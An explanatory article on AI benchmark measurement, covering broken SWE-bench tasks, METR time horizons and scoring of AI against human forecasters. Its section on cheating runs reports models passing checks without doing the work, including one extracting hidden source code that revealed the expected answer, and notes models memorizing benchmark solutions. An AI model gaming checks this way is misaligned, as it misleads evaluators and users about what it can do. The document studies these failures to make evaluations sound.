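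The old score ignored sessions without errors, so an agent got no credit for avoiding mistakes, but it was still a reasonable measure of how quickly an agent recovers from them. The old method of detecting errors is harder to defend, because its simple rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed errors hidden inside longer commands. An AI judge now decides whether each command failed and why.

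Arena reports that "many models have shifted", but it changed the detection and the formula together, so the new ranking doesn't show how much each change contributed. The overall ranking probably shifted less, because Agent Arena averaged five measures at its launch in June, which made bash recovery a fifth of the total.

On September 30, Arena had corrected a similar problem in its steerability score. That score measured how often an agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to succeed. The new version also gives credit for getting things right the first time.

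### Broken tasks in both SWE-bench benchmarks

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task's tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. Another task's description covers only one bug, but its tests check for fixes to three.

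OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks during training. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce the original code changes for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so from a task's ID alone.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If they were all impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%, but Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of September 1, 2026. That score leaves only 15 failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the flawed tasks. It may have memorized some of the solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning contained details from the project's later release notes. Stronger models may also be better at guessing what a project's developers would have named a function.

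The top three entries in Vals AI's list are only four tasks apart, so a decision about the disputed tasks could easily reorder them. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are close to the maximum, and Epoch AI marks it "Flawed".

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but later withdrew that advice. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates the withdrawal to July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and that a separate review by software engineers found 249. Some tests reject correct patches, as in SWE-bench Verified, while others accept incomplete ones. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had already reported an audit of 100 random tasks, in which overly lenient tests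 were the most common fault. It also describes a task whose tests require the wrong answer.

The top-scoring agent had solved 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. Excluding the 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken leaves 482, and the agent's success rate on those could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, depending on how many of its successes were on broken tasks. The agent's task-by-task results would give the exact figure, and rescoring every agent on the same 482 tasks would show whether the ranking changes.

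According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI hasn't recommended another replacement, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June.

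## Task length at 50 or 80 percent success: METR's time horizons

A success rate doesn't show how hard the tasks are, and it stops separating agents once most of them score near the top. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses task length instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon, partly to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 on one scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has an estimated 50% chance of completing. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

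### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures task length. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates.

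The model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula for the chance of success on a task of length $t$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in Arena's Bradley-Terry formula:

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

When $t = h$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero and the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the recorded results most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

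To find the horizon for another success level $p$, take the log-odds of both sides and solve for $t$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta(\log h - \log t_p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad t_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 80%, the fraction is 1/4, so $t_{80} = h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. A model's 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon if its slope is 1, and a sixteenth if its slope is 0.5.

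The 50% success rate is an average over tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In late 2025, the choice between a 50% and an 80% success threshold determined which of two models had the longer time horizon. METR (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. At 80%, METR reported 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 32 minutes for Codex-Max.

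| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 27 min | 0.585 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 min | 32 min | 0.855 |

The curves cross at the success level where both models have the same horizon. Setting the two expressions for $t_p$ equal gives

$$\log\frac{289}{162} = \left(\frac{1}{0.585} - \frac{1}{0.855}\right)\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The left side is 0.579 and the bracket is 0.540, so the log-odds are 1.07 and $p$ is about 74.5%. Both models have that chance of success on a 46-minute task. Opus has the longer horizon at any success level below 74.5%, and Codex-Max at any level above it.

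METR's figures for Codex-Max differ slightly. Its evaluation report rounds the 80% horizon to 30 minutes, and a January 2026 list puts the 50% horizon at 173 minutes. Any combination of these figures puts the crossing between 74% and 76%.

The uncertainty about the models themselves is much larger. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus, and from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes for Codex-Max. The interval for Codex-Max's 80% horizon runs from 9 to 80 minutes, and Opus's estimate of 27 minutes is well inside that range. Both models attempted the same tasks, so they share some of the error, and the comparison is a little more certain than the separate intervals suggest. METR still sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Codex-Max's 80% horizon is 19% longer than Opus's, so the two are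 effectively tied at that level. Opus's 50% horizon is 78% longer than Codex-Max's, which is a larger difference but still uncertain.

### Why the slope is hard to estimate

METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same fitted curve. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks independently. A model that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on short ones. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* suggests that success through luck or overfitting on tasks of eight hours or more raised Opus 4.5's result. METR's task set had only 14 tasks that long.

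Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. In March 2026, METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success in the results of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. This lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. The logistic formula puts success on the shortest tasks close to certain, so a few failures there make the slope shallower, and the curve then overstates success on the longest tasks.

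METR had also made the slopes too shallow by mistakenly including a penalty on steep slopes in its program until March 3, 2026. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised their 80% horizons. The 2025 figures for Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max predate the correction.

METR then compared about a dozen ways of fitting the curve, testing each on task families it had held out. The version that gave every model the same slope predicted best. With a common slope, the ratio between two models' horizons is the same at every success level, so their curves cannot cross. This result is a good reason to doubt a reversal that depends entirely on Opus and Codex-Max having different slopes, though it doesn't prove that their slopes are equal.

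The 80% horizons also fall in or near a range where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to replace the straight-line relation between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do 30-minute ones, but a much larger one to get from 30 minutes to five hours. A gap between 27 and 32 minutes, at the edge of that range, may reflect almost no difference in ability.

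### How the task set moves the estimates

In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, some of them because the description was confusing or the scoring was wrong. It also moved to different testing software. These are some of the 50% horizons before and after, in minutes:

| | Old set | New set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
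| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The ranking of these models stayed the same, but a bet that GPT-5 had a horizon of at least three hours would have lost under the old task set and won under the new one. Some of the change comes from new runs, so this isn't strictly a reversal. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new horizon is an estimate of a slightly different quantity.

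A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. When METR counted only the tasks it had kept private, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this excluded five AI research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. Dropping seven faulty tasks from the Codex-Max evaluation raised that model's horizon by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, but GPT-5's rose by the same percentage, so the comparison between them didn't change.

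The human times are uncertain too. METR ignores failed human attempts, although someone giving up after five hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that taking failures into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. Claims about the rate of progress are therefore much safer than claims that a model has passed a particular number of hours.

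### Runs in which the model cheated

A model sometimes passes a task's automatic check without doing the work. METR calls this cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In the Codex-Max evaluation, an AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. METR scored those as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the model's horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes, which is still shorter than Opus 4.5's.

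Counting them as successes and also dropping the seven faulty tasks gives about 5 hours 15 minutes, above Opus's 4 hours 49 minutes. But a ranking based on those numbers would be wrong unless METR rescored Opus in the same way.

How cheating was treated mattered far more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

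| Cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The Decoder reports at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If these two horizons stay as published, Sol's point estimate is below both when cheating counts as failure and above both otherwise. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

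The estimates are so far apart because the task set has too few long tasks to constrain the curve at that length. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and none is over 30 hours. A few more successes on the longest tasks can move the 50% point far beyond the length of any task in the set.

Scoring cheats as failures measures how often a model does the work within the rules. This suits an employer, who gains little from a program that copied an expected answer. But it can understate ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Excluding the runs where a model cheated is safe only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, excluding those runs removes likely failures and inflates the horizon. Counting cheats as successes measures how often the model gets past the checker, which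 is a different skill from doing the task. When a comparison is close, the best remedy is to fix the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks.

The choice sometimes makes no difference to a judgment about danger. In the Codex-Max report, METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing, and every estimate for that model was far below 20 hours. Sol's estimates fall on both sides of 20 hours, and METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research.

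### Horizons beyond 16 hours

By February 2026, METR was describing the expanded task set as nearly saturated. It warns on its dashboard that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. On November 20, it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

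The update includes much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This figure is second-hand and has no uncertainty interval.

METR also added work that a program can't easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on checkable software tasks therefore doesn't extend to a week of choosing research directions. Even among tasks with clear answers, METR had found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer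 by sight than for software.

METR no longer relies on the time horizon alone to judge new models. In its November summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this judgment mainly on a task that involves speeding up a small language model's training, and on information from Anthropic.

### Which success level to use

The right level depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a task would take a person $t$ hours, and a model does it at negligible cost. If nobody checks the result and a failure costs $L$ hours of repairs and damage, delegating the task pays when

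$$(1-p)L < t, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > 1 - \frac{t}{L}.$$

A failure that costs twice the original work requires a success rate above 50%, one that costs five times as much requires 80%, and one that costs fifty times as much requires 98%. If a quick check catches every failure, the requirement is much lower. A check that takes a tenth of the working time makes delegation worthwhile above 10%, because the person can still do the task after a failure. (All of this concerns a single attempt. Several attempts with a reliable check would do better.)

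The 50% horizon is more practical for tracking progress over years, because estimates at higher success levels depend more on the shape of the curve and on broken tasks. The formula can produce a horizon for any level. At 99%, it gives about 7 seconds for Opus 4.5 and 45 seconds for Codex-Max, but these figures are not measurements. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, so its 99% horizon would be zero.

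Someone deciding whether to use a model usually knows how long the tasks are and wants the chance of success, so the curve is more useful than either horizon. These are the fitted chances for the two models of late 2025:

| Task length | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 42% |

The models perform about equally well on short tasks, but Opus has a visible lead on long ones. A headline about which model leads at 50% or 80% success doesn't show this difference.

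Two horizons are enough to reconstruct the fitted curve, but not to tell how well it fits the data. To judge the fit, readers need the observed success rates at each task length, with their uncertainty. METR's dashboard plots each task's success rate alongside the curve, and Fithian recommends reading horizons together with diagnostic plots. METR would prefer a more flexible curve for high success levels, but says it has too few tasks to fit many more parameters.

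## AI forecasters against human forecasters

A single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was good. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster may have misjudged it, or it may be one of the three cases in ten that the forecast allowed for. Comparing AI systems with human forecasters therefore requires many questions and a scoring rule, and the choice of rule can change which group scores better.

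### Scoring a probability

Let $p$ be the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two common scores are

$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2, \qquad \text{log score} = y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

A lower Brier score is better, and so is a log score closer to zero. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of −0.22. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.64 and −1.61. Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

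Scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A Brier score on a yes-or-no question can't be worse than 1, while a log score has no lower limit. Suppose forecaster A gives each of ten events a 99% chance, forecaster B gives each a 75% chance, and nine of the ten happen. A has the better average Brier score (0.098 against 0.113, where lower is better), but B has the better average log score (−0.40 against −0.47, where higher is better).

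| | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.098 | 0.113 | A |
| Average log score | −0.470 | −0.398 | B |
| Accuracy (share on the right side of 50%) | 90% | 90% | Tie |

Real rankings can also change with the scoring rule. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) gave four AI models the same saved search results and scored them on 144 prediction-market questions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came third by Brier score but first by accuracy, at 66.0%. GPT-5.6 Terra came first by Brier score and second by accuracy, at 64.2%. The Brier gaps among the top three were within the noise, so neither ranking reliably shows which model is best. Accuracy also treats forecasts of 51% and 99% alike. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) advise against using it as the main score because it doesn't reward honest probabilities.

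Brier scores, where lower is better, also depend on the mix of questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin flips and 50 rare events that each have a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% on every coin flip averages 0.125. A forecaster who gives 5% on every rare event but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 does better, averaging about 0.10.

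Metaculus compares two forecasters with a head-to-head score:

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{probability the bots gave to what happened}}{\text{probability the humans gave to what happened}}$$

If the bots give an event a 60% chance and the humans give it 75%, the bots score −22.3 when the event happens and +47.0 when it doesn't. A score near zero is roughly a percentage difference, so −5 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 5% less probability than the humans did.

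### FutureEval since 2024

FutureEval is a series of Metaculus tournaments for AI forecasting programs, or bots. Ten "Pros", people Metaculus selects for their forecasting records, answer some of the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros beat a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time.

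The intervals through spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*. The summer interval is approximate and follows from the p-value.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
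| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | No |

The bots have clearly closed most of the gap since mid-2025, but they may not have closed all of it. The latest gap isn't significant, but neither was the gap in late 2024. Anyone who treated that result as a tie would have concluded that bots had caught up, yet they lost by 20 points two seasons later.

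Calling a tie requires evidence that the gap is small, not just a lack of evidence that a gap exists. One possible rule is that the whole interval must lie within five points of zero. Under that rule, spring 2026 counts as a tie and summer 2026 doesn't, because the summer interval is wider, even though the measured gap was smaller in summer. With scores as scattered as in spring, narrowing the interval to one point on either side of the measured gap would take about 1,300 questions, compared with the 99 the Pros answered.

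The published spring and summer p-values can't be compared directly. Spring's 0.247 comes from a one-sided test of whether the Pros were better. The two-sided equivalent is about 0.49, which can be compared with summer's 0.935.

### Teams and individuals

The spring forecasts support several different answers to whether bots had caught up:

| What counts | Result in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Average score, teams of ten | Pros ahead by 1.25, not significant |
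| Share of questions won, teams of ten | Pros won 64% |
| Average score on numeric questions | Bots ahead by 3.47 |
| Individuals, by total score | Nine of ten Pros beat every bot |
| Individuals, by average score | At most four of ten Pros beat every bot |

If the teams had been evenly matched on every question, a split as uneven as 64 to 36 would occur only about 1% of the time, so the Pros were clearly better by number of questions won. The average was nearly even because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. Counting wins is the weaker rule because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who says 71% when a rival correctly says 70% will win 70% of the time, despite being slightly less accurate on average.

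The bots' lead on numeric questions rests on only 27 questions, and Metaculus puts little trust in such breakdowns. Numeric questions had also given bots an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill. When a question with a whole-number answer, such as a count of aircraft, appeared in a format that allowed decimals, a bot could inflate its score by putting all its probability on the whole numbers, whereas humans had to draw their forecasts by hand on a screen. Metaculus converted such questions to a different format.

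The last two rows of the table differ in how they treat missing forecasts. Metaculus ranks individuals by their total "peer score", which compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. A skipped question scores zero, the same as an average performance. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th by total. Its average of 23.16 would have put it fifth, ahead of six Pros, but the interval around that average runs from 11.2 to 35.1, so it could be largely due to luck. Ranking by total also usefully discourages forecasters from answering only when they feel confident.

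In summer, four of ten Pros beat every individual bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places. The drop from nine Pros to four is consistent with better bots, but the field also grew from 173 bots to 274, which makes an unusually lucky top score more likely. A forecaster can also gamble deliberately for a top score. Paleka and colleagues describe one who, before an election, treats one candidate's victory as certain and bases every other forecast on it. This forecaster has a good chance of finishing first and a good chance of failing badly, while an honest forecaster finishes somewhere in between.

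Teams reduce this kind of noise. For the mean $\bar p$ of several forecasts $p_i$,

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \text{average of } (p_i - y)^2 - \text{variance of the } p_i.$$

If two forecasters give 50% and 90% to an event that happens, their Brier scores average 0.13, but their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09. Metaculus uses the median forecast for yes-or-no questions, so this calculation doesn't apply exactly, though the median also reduces the effect of individual errors. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

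Adding more bots to a team eventually lowers its score, because the added bots are worse and, where they rely on the same models, tend to make the same mistakes. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the top-ten team had been in 2024. The bots were therefore level with the Pros or well behind them, depending on how many were on the team.

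Metaculus picks the bot team by results on questions that the Pros don't answer. If it used the questions that both bots and Pros answer, the team would include some bots that had just been lucky on them. In spring, the rule put laertes and nostreambot on the team and left out cassi and jonahSingerbot, which made the top ten over all questions. Metaculus also gives some of the qualifying questions less weight when their outcomes are likely to be related. Without the weights, the eighth and tenth bots would have swapped places, but the team would have been the same. If a team member misses a question, the team forecast uses the other members' forecasts.

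The ten Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so even their individual scores may already include some of the benefit of a team.

A bot's rank also depends on which humans it is compared with. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to humans and bots, one of Metaculus' own bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans, in the top 3%. But *AI forecasting in 2026* also ranks it against only the 54 humans who answered more than three quarters of the questions, where 33rd place is below the middle. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the same Cup, and on August 20 bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that luck plays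 a large part in any forecasting contest, and treats humans and AI systems as roughly level after the spring Cup, even though humans took the top two places.

### Matching the time of the forecasts

Someone who forecasts later usually knows more. Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass a bill by the end of March. On March 2, a human forecasts 40%. A committee approves the bill on March 6. At 10:00 on March 9, the human raises the forecast to 80% and a bot forecasts 70%. The bill passes.

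| Human forecast used | Human's Brier score | Bot's Brier score | Bot's head-to-head score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9, 10:00 | 0.04 | 0.09 | −13.4 |
| March 2 | 0.36 | 0.09 | +56.0 |

The bot loses to the forecast from the same hour and easily beats the one from a week earlier. The head-to-head score makes it possible to separate the two effects:

$$\underbrace{100\ln\tfrac{70}{40}}_{+56.0} = \underbrace{100\ln\tfrac{70}{80}}_{-13.4} + \underbrace{100\ln\tfrac{80}{40}}_{+69.3}$$

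The last term is how much the human improved by reading a week of news. It has nothing to do with the bot, so reporting +56.0 as a difference in skill would be an error. The figure could still be a fair comparison of two services if a client gets human forecasts once a week and a bot's forecast every hour. The bot's advantage would then be that it is cheap to update.

FutureEval scores the Pros and the bots on the forecasts that stand when a question closes. In spring, the Pros had three days to answer, and the bots had the final hour and a half. The Pros could revise until the end, but a Pro who answered on the first day and didn't revise was relying on information up to three days older than the bots had. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, so they couldn't copy them.

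### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. An earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that GPT-4.5, the best model in the sample, had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in late 2026.

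The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports one-sided p-values from tests for a difference: 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.15 and 0.16 for entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. As with FutureEval, "parity" here means that the tests found no clear difference. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first in the table that de Neufville reproduces.

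The human forecasts date from 2024, so the new systems and the superforecasters answered different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty to make their scores comparable. As a simplified example, suppose superforecasters scored 0.10 on the 2024 questions, where an older model scored 0.15 (lower is better). A new system scores 0.12 on the 2026 questions, where the same older model scores 0.17. The superforecasters have the better raw score, but each is 0.05 better than the older model, so the adjusted result is a tie. But if the older model did worse in 2026 only because its knowledge was out of date, the questions weren't harder and the adjustment overstates the new system's performance. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

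A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier update objected that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd. That comparison favors the humans. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

The choice of questions has also changed the verdict. ForecastBench has "market" questions, taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and "dataset" questions, generated from sources such as economic statistics. Its preliminary leaderboard covers only dataset questions, because those give results within days. In April 2026, some people cited that leaderboard as evidence that AI had matched human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* replied that superforecasters were still first on the full leaderboard and led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work,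 so it has a stake in the answer, but the two leaderboards did disagree. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions as well.

Those April scores can't be compared with later ones. *The copier line*, a recomputation of ForecastBench's results from August 2026, found that the superforecasters' published index had fallen by 4.7 points in four months. Their forecasts and underlying adjusted score hadn't changed, only the reference value ForecastBench uses to convert scores into the index.

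*The copier line* also proposes a different opponent, the market price that ForecastBench shows forecasters, which is frozen ten days before their forecasts are due. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore match the superforecasters without showing that it knows more than the market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* similarly objects that an AI that follows market prices will move whenever the market does. A system that looks up the current price also benefits from ten days of other people's forecasting that the frozen price doesn't reflect. Paleka and colleagues suggest showing past market prices to every system and scoring only how much it improves on them.

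### Leaked answers in retrospective tests

Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often test forecasters on questions whose answers are already known. The forecaster must not see anything published after the supposed forecast date. Many researchers rely on a search engine's date filter to ensure this, but the filter fails when a page changes and keeps its old date. For example, a preview of a football match may later contain the final score. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions each and found such leaks pervasive.

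To measure how much date-filtered searches leak, Tao and colleagues saved search results while questions were still open, then repeated the searches for 60 of the questions with date filters on after the outcomes were known. The filtered results from the search service Exa came close to stating the outcome for 92% of the questions.

| What Gemini 3.8 Flash read | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Results saved before the outcome (search service Tavily) | 0.224 |
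| Later search with Tavily's date filter | 0.137 |
| Later search with Exa's date filter | 0.080 |

On the full set of questions, market prices scored 0.176 and Gemini, reading only saved results, scored 0.218. A researcher who trusted either date filter would have wrongly concluded that Gemini beats the market.

Even a faint leak can do this. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) models a leak as a pull of strength $w$ from the honest forecast toward the outcome, so that the forecaster's error shrinks by the factor $1-w$ and

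$$\text{Brier with leak} = (1-w)^2 \times \text{honest Brier}.$$

With $w = 0.25$, if the forecast for an event that happened would have been 90% without the leak, the leak improves the Brier score by only 0.004. If it would have been 20%, the leak raises it to 40% and improves the score by 0.28. The leak helps most on surprising outcomes, where human forecasters without it do worst.

Careful filtering can't remove every clue, because the choice of questions can also give away answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a yes could not have been confirmed before then. A forecaster who knows the test took place in 2025 can therefore tell that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set had resolved early in this way. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions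 for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the test date.

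## Forecasting questions about AI milestones

Someone has to rule on what happened before a forecast can be scored. When the forecast is about AI progress, people can look at the same images or proofs and still disagree about the ruling.

### The image-generation bet

In 2022, image generators could draw most objects but often combined them wrongly. When a user asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader named Vitor $100 that AI would master it by June 2025.

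Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reproduces the terms of the bet. On June 1, 2025, the two bettors would give five prompts to the best image model available, which Alexander could choose, and generate ten images for each. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of its ten images was "correct in every particular". Alexander needed three successes to win. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

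Allowing ten images per prompt makes the test much easier, just as pass@$k$ raises the scores of coding agents. If the images are independent, a model that gets one image in ten right would pass any given prompt 65% of the time and meet the bet's terms 77% of the time, compared with less than 1% if it were allowed only one image per prompt.

Three months into the bet, Alexander tried the prompts on newer models and announced that he had won. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he gave Google's Imagen three successes and Google's Parti two. Parti got a third prompt right on its eleventh image, so by his scoring it would also have won if the limit had been eleven images.

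Readers objected to the scoring. Imagen refused to draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a small hat as a farmer. The data-labeling company Surge AI then asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures.

| Prompt | Alexander | Surge AI's raters |
|---|---|---|
| Man looking at a cat in a top hat | Success | 9 of 10 approved the best image |
| Child on a llama with a bell on its tail | Success | 5 of 10 approved the best image |
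| Farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | Success | Failure |
| Woman with a raven holding a key | Failure | Failure |
| Astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick | Failure | Failure |

The terms didn't specify how many raters had to approve an image, and the raters split evenly over whether a globe near the llama's tail was a bell. The tie didn't matter, because the llama would have given Alexander only two successes. He also needed the farmer image, and none of the raters thought the robot in it looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and added it to his public list of mistakes, according to *Edwin Chen*, an entry named after Surge AI's founder in an unofficial archive of the blog.

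The claim had a second problem, which got less attention than the argument about bells and farmers. The terms called for a test on June 1, 2025, but Alexander had treated them as allowing one at any time up to that date.

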